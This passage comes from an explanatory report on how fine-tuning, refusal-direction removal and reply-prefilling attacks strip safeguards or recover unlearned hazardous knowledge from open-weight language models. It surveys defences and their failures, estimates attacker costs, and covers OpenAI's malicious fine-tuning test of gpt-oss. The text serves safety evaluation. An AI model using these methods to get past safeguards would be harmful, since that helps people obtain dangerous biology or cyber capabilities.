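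These results are an exception to the pattern of cautious estimates, but they do not contradict the reasoning behind it. Tampering is guaranteed to do at least as well as prompting only if both can use the same inputs, and here the tampered models received one message while Cascade sent several. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate for a chatbot should therefore test the fine-tuned model in conversations of several messages.

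Single-message tampering did correlate with Cascade's success, and Che and colleagues count this in favour of their method. But the correlation deserves the same caution as their results for ordinary prompts, because it comes from the same nine models, which they considered too few to draw a firm conclusion about those prompts.

### When a cautious estimate is too high

For a closed model, the most practical objection to tampering tests is that fine-tuning makes nearly every model look unsafe. RR's score on WMDP-Bio reached 0.28 under prompt attacks and 0.66 under tampering, and ELM's reached 0.38 and 0.71. Suppose a company will not release any model that scores above 0.50 under attack. All six usable models would pass a test that used only prompts and fail one that used tampering, so neither test would help the company choose between them.

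The size of a model's gain from tampering also does little to predict its gain from prompts. RMU gained 8 points from prompts and 31 from tampering, while RR gained 2 and 40. A developer who chose between them by the tampering result would prefer RMU, even though it gained more from prompts. Over the six usable models the two gains correlate at 0.47, but that depends entirely on ELM, which gained the most from both. Without ELM the correlation is −0.65. Six models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they show that tampering can give a cautious estimate of the gain from prompts without ranking the models correctly.

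An estimate can also be cautious without being very informative. Without running any attacks, one could guess that an unlearned model would never score above the original's 0.70. That guess exceeds the best prompt result for all eight methods. For the six usable models, the best tampering attack averaged 0.645 and the best prompt attack 0.335. The tampering estimate was therefore about 5 points lower than the guess, but still 31 points above the best prompt result.

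The gap counts as an error only if 0.335 is close to the best that prompts can do. That figure is the best result from five general-purpose attacks, and better prompts could narrow the gap. The prompt search that Łucki and colleagues adapted to RMU recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on Zephyr-7B, whereas the best prompt attack in Che's study recovered 18% on the study's own RMU model. Someone who had seen only the 18% result would have thought the fine-tuning result exaggerated the risk. Customers of a closed service could not run the adapted search, because it needs the model's internals, but a prompt that someone else found with it might still work for them.

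Che and colleagues want evaluators to run tampering tests in addition to prompt attacks. Casper goes further and argues that resistance to short fine-tuning attacks could be the basis of a closed model's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. If a model keeps its general abilities and its biology score stays low after varied and competent fine-tuning, that is good evidence that the knowledge will be hard to recover with prompts too. If the score rises, the knowledge is recoverable, but the evaluator still has to find out whether prompts can recover it. The score rose for all six usable unlearned models, so for now the safety case is mostly a goal.

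Fine-tuning might create the weakness it appears to reveal. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) attacked closed models that customers can fine-tune, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by pairing methods of fine-tuning with ways of prompting the resulting models. It found that models efficiently learn to be susceptible to jailbreaks. This is a real threat where customers can fine-tune a model, but where they cannot, a weakness created by fine-tuning is not evidence about the original model.

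Che and colleagues warn that models not based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct may behave differently. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 models, including several from the Qwen3 and Mistral families, and found that high harmfulness scores after fine-tuning are not limited to Llama. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness averaged 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA. A form of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 and was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. Averages this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. In Che's experiments, it was one of the two tampering attacks whose results tracked those of the secret prompt attack. Running an unfamiliar prompt attack on Hossain's 21 models would show whether that relationship holds beyond a single model family.

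## Attempts to make removal last

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it for as long as they like, so a developer who publishes weights needs a safeguard that survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Some researchers have tried to build one by training a finished model so that later fine-tuning recovers less of the removed knowledge. Others have kept the dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

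### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR withstood most fine-tuning in the study by Che and colleagues, but it left their model barely able to write. It runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop plays the attacker and the outer loop plays the defender. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out a version that protects refusals. Each round goes as follows:

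1. The training program copies the current weights and picks an attack from a fixed list. Each attack is a particular way of fine-tuning on harmful text.
2. In the inner loop, it fine-tunes the copy for a few steps, as a real attacker would.
3. It measures how far the attacked copy now prefers harmful replies to refusals.
4. In the outer loop, it works out which change would make the attacked copy prefer refusals again, and applies that change to the original weights.
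5. It discards the copy and starts the next round.

If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights that attack $a$ produces from the starting weights $\theta$, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is the loss from step 3. $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises when the model gets worse at harmless text or when its activations on that text drift from their original values, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $L_{\text{retain}}$. Kuo and colleagues ran 750 rounds of 4 to 16 attack steps each, for a total of 3,000 to 12,000 simulated steps.

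The invented model with a gate $g$ and a stored fact $k$ shows what the inner loop adds. Its probability of a right answer is $p = \sigma(gk)$, and unlearning has set $g$ to 0 and left $k$ at 5. The slope of $p$ with respect to $k$ is $p(1-p)g$, which is zero when the gate is closed, so ordinary unlearning does not shrink $k$. One simulated attack step opens the gate to 0.5 and raises $p$ to 0.92. The slope is now $0.07 \times 0.5 = 0.035$, so the outer loop pushes $k$ down.

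But the slope with respect to the gate is $0.07 \times 5 = 0.35$, ten times as large. Both figures use the common simplification that a change to the original weights carries over unchanged to the attacked copy. The outer loop will therefore mostly close the gate further, which delays an attacker but leaves most of the fact in place. Nobody has shown that TAR does this in a real network, but it would explain a defence that holds for a while and then fails.

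The outer loop also trains the model against only the attacks on the list. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that training against a wider mix might protect against more kinds of attack.

SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the weights so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. A step that makes the model better at harmful replies then makes it worse at everything else, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is of little use.

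### What other groups found when they attacked these defences

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could defeat safeguards that had looked durable in their developers' own tests. A defence that holds at one learning rate may fail at another, so a fair test has to include a search for settings that defeat it.

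Hossain and colleagues built that search into TamperBench. They paired each of 21 models with each of nine attacks and automatically searched 40 combinations of settings per pair, for 7,560 trials in all. They then reported the most harmful result among trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its starting value.

The limit keeps the search from favoring settings that badly damage the model. Without the limit, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful under full fine-tuning also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged does not refuse harmful requests, but its answers may be too poor to be useful.

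All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each producing a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened and released. TAR did best, lowering the worst score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that 0.27 difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because the 10% limit is measured from each model's own score before tampering, it does not count this loss.

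CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept the model's abilities but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks, where its worst score was 0.87. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, after which harmfulness averaged 0.26 instead of 0.35.

Released weights might come from an unlucky training run, so Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, each on three models. With four of the defences, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet harmfulness still averaged 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

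Larger models were not more resistant either. A shorter search, using 64 harmful examples and LoRA, brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, both higher than the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families.

The MMLU-Pro scores come from only 560 questions, which gives a score near 45% a standard error of about two percentage points. The 10% limit allows a drop of 4.5 points from that score, so by chance some damaged models will have passed and some sound ones will have been excluded. This makes close comparisons between defences less reliable but does not affect the finding that every model failed.

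TamperBench tests refusal, and a model that refuses to answer usually still contains the relevant knowledge. Hossain and colleagues say they did not study methods meant to remove knowledge from a model. Their results therefore show how easily tampering removes refusal, but leave open whether some form of unlearning could resist tampering better.

Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM in May 2026 without fine-tuning. One attack permanently removed a refusal direction from the weights, and the other supplied the opening words of the model's reply. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after the refusal direction was removed.

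| Test set | Defence | No attack | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% |

SEAM's training makes harmful fine-tuning backfire, so it does nothing against an attacker who never fine-tunes. TAR held up better, but how much better is unclear because Kuo and colleagues report 33% for TAR on HarmBench in one table and 77% in another, for what they describe as the same search.

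The scoring also favours the attacker. A request counts as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded, and a language model judges whether the replies are harmful. When the researchers chose a single variant in advance, SEAM's figures were 58%, 84% and 8% on the three test sets, and TAR's were 6%, 30% and 40%. Even so, defences meant for open-weight models had not been tested against a well-known attack that needs few resources.

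### Newer methods and the attacks their developers ran

Several groups published unlearning methods in 2026 that they report are more resistant to tampering. The methods were tested against such different attacks that their scores cannot be put in one ranking.

#### BECON slows the attacker down

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a method that aims to give a released model weights from which fine-tuning on harmful text makes little progress. It reshapes the harmful loss $L_H$ around those weights in two ways.

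It makes the gradient small. A short step of length $\rho$ in the best direction lowers the harmful loss by about $\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert$, so a small gradient means a small gain. It also widens the ratio between the steepest curvature, $\sigma_{\max}$, and the flattest, $\sigma_{\min}$. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds $2/\sigma_{\max}$, so one very steep direction forces the attacker to take small steps everywhere. At a rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, the share of the distance still left along the flattest direction after $t$ steps is

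$$\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{t}.$$

After 16 steps, 19% of the distance remains if the steepest curvature is 10 times the flattest, and 85% remains if it is 100 times the flattest.

The formula describes an idealised bowl-shaped loss, but Nguyen and colleagues also measured the delay. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and recorded what share of the replies to malicious prompts a moderation model flagged.

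| Passes over the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

A developer who stopped testing after ten passes would have reported almost complete protection. At 20 passes RepNoise did better than BECON, and at 100 the three were level. The learning rate mattered as much as the length of the attack, since increasing it fivefold raised BECON's figure from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

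They also added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B. Three passes of fine-tuning on forget-set text raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 51% with NPO alone but left it at 26% with BECON. In a separate test with 60 texts, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. BECON looks better here than the smoothing techniques of Fan and colleagues, whose best result with 60 texts was 55%. But three passes is less than the shortest attack in the table above, and BECON would be expected to look good after so little fine-tuning.

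#### Unlearning in directions that fine-tuning rarely uses

Xiao and colleagues used their account of major and minor directions to design minor component unlearning (MCU). It removes the major directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training mostly changes the minor ones.

The forget set stated the facts behind 144 biology questions in short sentences, three per question. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 80% of the set for 100 passes, tested it on the questions behind the remaining 20%, and reported the highest accuracy it reached at any stage of this attack.

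Adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy after the attack only from 49.8% to 48.7%. Combining MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier method that removes widely shared directions from each weight update, gave better results. When Xiao and colleagues used an unlearning loss called MLP Breaking alone, accuracy after the attack was 58.8%. Adding CIR lowered this to 29.7%, and adding MCU as well lowered it to 26.4%, close to guessing. MMLU, a measure of general ability, fell only slightly, from 65.1% for the original model to 64.5%.

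That is a stronger result than any unlearning method achieved in the study by Che and colleagues, and it is mostly due to CIR. But the task was narrower, because the model only had to forget the facts behind 144 questions, and a developer worried about misuse wants to remove a whole field. The attacker also trained only on facts that were not in the test. A real attacker would train on the papers that contain the answers.

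The same group trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, but this attack brought biology accuracy only to 28.0%. An attacker who could run it would already have the original model and would not need the unlearned one.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) introduced a related method. Sondej and Yang also designed CIR. RepSelect adds up the gradients from the whole forget set, finds the 512 strongest directions in the total, damps them and applies the result as one update. It damps each direction twice, once on the input side of the weight matrix and once on the output side, dividing each time by the direction's strength relative to the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest therefore shrinks to 1/400 of its original size.

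One attack trained a Llama-3.1-8B model, already modified by RepSelect, for ten passes over 282 short texts. On 95 other biology questions, the average probability the model gave to each token of the right answer rose from 0.017 to 0.033. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and targeted the directions it had changed reached only 0.023.

Sondej and colleagues report that RepSelect lowered this probability, measured after the attack, 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. This ratio overstates RepSelect's advantage, because they stopped every method as soon as it disturbed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by more than a small fixed amount, and by then RMU and NPO had barely begun to unlearn the biology. The comparison is useful because it shows that RepSelect unlearns more for a given amount of damage, but it does not show how well the other methods resist an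 attack once they have unlearned properly.

RepSelect was weaker against harmful habits. On replies about animal abuse, fine-tuning raised the average token probability in Llama from 0.128 back to 0.178. Sondej and colleagues argue that even a 13% reduction per token is large over a whole answer, because it multiplies the probability of a 50-token answer by $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.001. This is right for one particular answer, but an attacker does not need that exact wording, and the model may now be more likely to give a different harmful reply.

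#### Resisting one lesson without resisting all of them

A model may fail to relearn dangerous material because it has become bad at learning in general. Developers download open-weight models largely to adapt them, so a defence with this side effect would make the model much less useful.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, trace the problem to the way defences preserve ordinary abilities. Let $\theta$ be the defended model, $\theta_0$ the model before the defence, and $\Delta$ a simulated fine-tuning update. A defence can protect harmless abilities by making $\theta + \Delta$ answer harmless questions as $\theta_0$ does, but this penalises the model for learning, because $\Delta$ would have changed some of those answers even without the defence. Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), compares $\theta + \Delta$ with $\theta_0 + \Delta$ instead, so any change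 that both models share cancels out.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a Llama model with three billion weights to classify news stories. It reached 82.0% accuracy after ordinary GradDiff-style unlearning, 78.9% with a defence that used the fixed comparison, and 85.2% with UMU. The two defended models resisted relearning about equally well, so a test that measured only relearning would not have shown this difference in accuracy.

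The attacker trained on only 4 or 12 of the 40 questions and answers in the forget set, which covered TOFU's fictitious authors. With four examples, a Qwen model unlearned with RMU recovered to a score of 89, compared with 92 before unlearning. With UMU it recovered to 53, so someone with four examples could still retrieve much of the suppressed material. UMU did better on facts about real people that the models had learned in their main training. The same kind of attack brought a Llama model unlearned with RMU to 53% without UMU and 16% with it.

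The evidence for all four methods comes from the teams that designed them. CIR is a partial exception because Xiao and colleagues did not invent it, but they tested it as part of their own method. TAR also performed well in its developers' tests, so an attack by another group on the combination of CIR and MCU would be more informative than another attack by the combination's developers.

### Thousands of steps claimed, several hundred confirmed

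Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but second-party testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

Part of this gap comes from comparing examples with steps, since each step uses a whole batch of examples. Ten thousand examples make 625 steps in batches of 16, but 156 in batches of 64. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports.

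The rest comes largely from who chooses the attack. Hossain and colleagues showed this by running a weak attack and a strong one against the same defences. The weak attack used at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. When they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, every version of the two defences they tuned had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Researchers who reported only the weak attack could truthfully call Booster a success.

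The weak attack is still realistic in some cases. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so an attacker may get only a few harmful examples through, mixed in with many harmless ones. An attacker who downloads the weights controls both the number of steps and the data.

A model can also appear to resist fine-tuning because the method has damaged it, as happened with TAR. Casper and colleagues note that methods which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency.

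### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning has nothing to release and must teach the subject from the beginning.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is about 9,000 times as much text as the 64 excerpts Che and colleagues used in their shorter runs, and more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood.

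Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, estimated that filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents, so a model trained this way may be less useful to biologists. Unlearning with RMU similarly damaged harmless knowledge close to the forbidden subject.

Developers have to filter the data before the main training, so this method cannot repair an existing model. If the filter lets too much through, the developer may find out only at the end of an expensive training run. Nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filters. A larger model can learn more from each document, so the few that the filter misses might add more to its knowledge. It might also piece together some of the missing knowledge from harmless facts.

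Results from other groups are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering made little difference to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. This makes sense if a model can rebuild a narrow topic from the surrounding field and can learn to comply from a few examples.

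Computer security is a hard case because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question how well filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

#### A model can use what it reads

A model's lack of knowledge protects only against questions that it must answer from memory. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper. Many current systems search the web and read what they find, so a user may not have to supply the text.

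Casper and colleagues expect a model's ignorance of a subject to still hinder it somewhat, even when it can search for information. Human experts search for answers in their field more effectively than non-experts, and a model with no knowledge of a subject may likewise choose worse search terms and misjudge what it reads. The researchers knew of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped to stop the model from using information in supplied text, but fine-tuning removed that protection. The combined defences therefore leave the model durably ignorant of the information, but someone with the weights can still get it to use that information by fine-tuning it and supplying the text.

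#### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation can provide some of the benefit of filtering without sorting all the original training data. A developer makes an existing model unlearn the subject, then trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate that model's outputs. The old weights may still contain the suppressed knowledge, but the new network cannot copy what never appears in those outputs.

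Lee, Foote and colleagues showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that unlearning is harder to reverse after the unlearned model is distilled into a randomly initialized one. Sondej and colleagues estimate that this takes compute on the order of the model's original training, which rules it out for most people who only want to repair a model. Lee and colleagues reduced the compute by adding noise to the unlearned model's weights instead of starting from random ones. More noise erases more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At the strongest noise setting, on small synthetic tasks, this method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

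Distillation passes on any unwanted knowledge still present in the teacher's outputs, so its success depends on how well the first round of unlearning suppressed that knowledge there. Unlearning methods are fairly good at this, so combining them with distillation makes sense. The combination also gives a large developer a practical use for techniques like RMU, whose effects disappear quickly when an attacker has access to the original weights.

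### What resistance costs an attacker

A number of training steps is easier to judge when converted into money. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A model with seven billion weights therefore needs about 42 billion operations per token. The table assumes a rented graphics processor that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour.

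| Attack | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps of 8 excerpts | 65,536 | 7 seconds | Under 1 cent |
| 500 steps of 8 excerpts | 2 million | 3.6 minutes | 18 cents |
| 300 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 8.8 hours | $26 |

These are rough figures for a single run that goes well. Trying 40 combinations of settings for the longest attack would cost about $1,050, and a model with 100 times as many weights would cost 100 times as much per run. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

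Measured by computing cost, increasing the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs from 16 to several hundred adds almost no protection, because it raises the cost from less than a cent to less than a dollar. Filtering raises the cost several thousandfold, but nearly anyone who wants to do serious harm could still afford it. The cost of computing power alone will not stop an attacker at any level of resistance researchers have demonstrated on models of this size.

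The training text may be a bigger obstacle. At 8,000 tokens per paper, 300 million tokens is 37,500 papers, and someone has to know which ones to collect. O'Brien and colleagues had already assembled such a collection for their experiment. A person without training in biology would have to build one or find a published one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether needing such a collection would delay an attacker for long. It would not delay an attacker who needed the answer to only one question and had found the right paper, since they could put the paper in the prompt.

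## Who runs tampering tests, and what access they need

A developer can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, so any test of what they could turn it into has to come before release. The most fully documented example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist training data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

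Most of the fine-tuning attacks described so far trained a model to predict given texts. OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. In the first stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of them, and it did as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

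For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser. The training data included public and internal question sets, browsing tasks, and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. They added the protocols because early trials had shown that the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors. They also trained on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so a WMDP score would have meant little afterwards. They used four other biology tests instead, and the non-profit SecureBio ran four more.

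For cybersecurity, the model used a software terminal and, again, a browser. It was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The researchers blocked websites that published the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusal training.

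#### Biology

On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

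The fine-tuned model was generally more capable than the three open-weight models, but the researchers had not fine-tuned those models or given them the same tools, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get out of them. In a fairer comparison, using the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open-weight model scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available.

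#### Cybersecurity

Training slightly improved the model's score on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused the tests and browsing gave the fine-tuned model useful information only 4% of the time. The fine-tuned model's failures were mostly general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Three other ways of improving the score added at most four percentage points.

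An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how much this helps, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

which gives the percentage of challenges solved within $k$ attempts. Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ is below 1 if repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. Suppose $p$ is 0.2. If the attempts are independent ($\alpha = 1$), seven are enough to pass 75%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, it takes about 440. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for flaws might manage that many, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

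#### The decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the weights. OpenAI also considered threat models and available safeguards in making that decision.

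METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release. It saw a draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led OpenAI to correct a biology test that had overstated how well models performed. The review was narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether the release was wise. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

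### Looking for a maximum instead of a lost ability

In the unlearning experiments, full recovery meant returning to the model's score from before unlearning. OpenAI had no such target because it was trying to measure the highest capability an attacker could reach, including abilities the model had never had.

OpenAI needed no control model to separate recovered knowledge from new learning, because an attacker benefits from both. A low score is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the model is limited or that the evaluator didn't train it well enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that further training on the documents they had filtered out might have raised the scores. Even an attack with OpenAI's resources gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the weights.

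OpenAI's study is also the one where data filtering made little difference. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. This mainly shows that halving the data isn't enough. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the hazardous material.

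### Few developers publish such tests

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights. Developers had followed all four for one family and none for most families.

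Developers have also released weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma models and xAI's Grok 1 among the models that lack them. The lack of tests matters more, because such safeguards have held up poorly.

Removing a model's ordinary safeguards takes little effort, and altered models circulate widely. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an October 2026 interview that removing safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" when a team there tampered with several open-weight models. The models' capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that people had downloaded altered models 13 million times, counting more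 than 3,500 versions made with a single program.

A safety evaluation of the original release does not cover altered copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists to evaluate these copies before people use them, and that the models in use differ more and more from the tested model as people modify one another's versions.

At least one Chinese developer has endorsed tampering tests. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as guidance for developers of advanced open-weight models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. They want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. They also describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected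 security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Much of the argument for these tests comes from a small group of researchers. Stephen Casper, for example, co-wrote the original tampering study and the RAND review, and gave feedback on the Chinese framework. OpenAI's study is useful partly because it came from outside that group, and from a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model.

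### Access to closed models

The developer of a closed model can run any tampering test on it, but an outside evaluator can run only the tests that the access granted by the developer allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Security cost |
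|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning, with filters switched off or with a version trained without refusals | A malicious evaluator could misuse a version that does not refuse |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on chosen data and see some token probabilities and activations | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and leaked training data or attack methods could help attackers |
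| White-box | Also compute gradients, change activations and fine-tune with any loss | The evaluator may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights |

The first row includes a compromise in which the developer prepares a version without refusals and the evaluator tests it with ordinary prompts. The evaluator learns what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, without needing access to the weights. In its own testing, OpenAI used such versions of o3 for biology and of gpt-oss for AI research tasks. But the evaluator has to trust that the developer removed the refusals competently, and the tests may still miss knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Charnock and colleagues also warn that some developers report only results with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

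Grey-box access is enough for fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, one of the two attacks whose results tracked those of the secret prompt attack. An evaluator could do this through a fine-tuning service without seeing the weights. Pruning, the other attack, requires editing the weights, so the developer might have to run it for the evaluator.

Some companies already sell fine-tuning to customers. According to the Future of Life Institute's list, OpenAI offered fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, and Google offered it for several Gemini 2.5 models. A company can screen the data its customers train on, so an evaluator needs to fine-tune without that screening to find out what would happen if a customer got past it.

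#### Protecting the weights during a test

The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator send commands through a restricted interface. The evaluator might submit training examples and receive only test scores. For more sensitive work, the evaluator can go to the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues also suggest practices from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every operation and confidentiality agreements. They think these measures can probably keep the risk manageable.

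Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let an evaluator run tests without the evaluator or the developer exposing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues say such privacy tools still need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Any of these arrangements also takes up the developer's staff time.

Short testing periods also limit what evaluators can do. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released them. With less than about three weeks, evaluators usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. This is a particular problem for fine-tuning, because a poorly chosen learning rate can make a weak safeguard look strong.

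### What official guidance asks for

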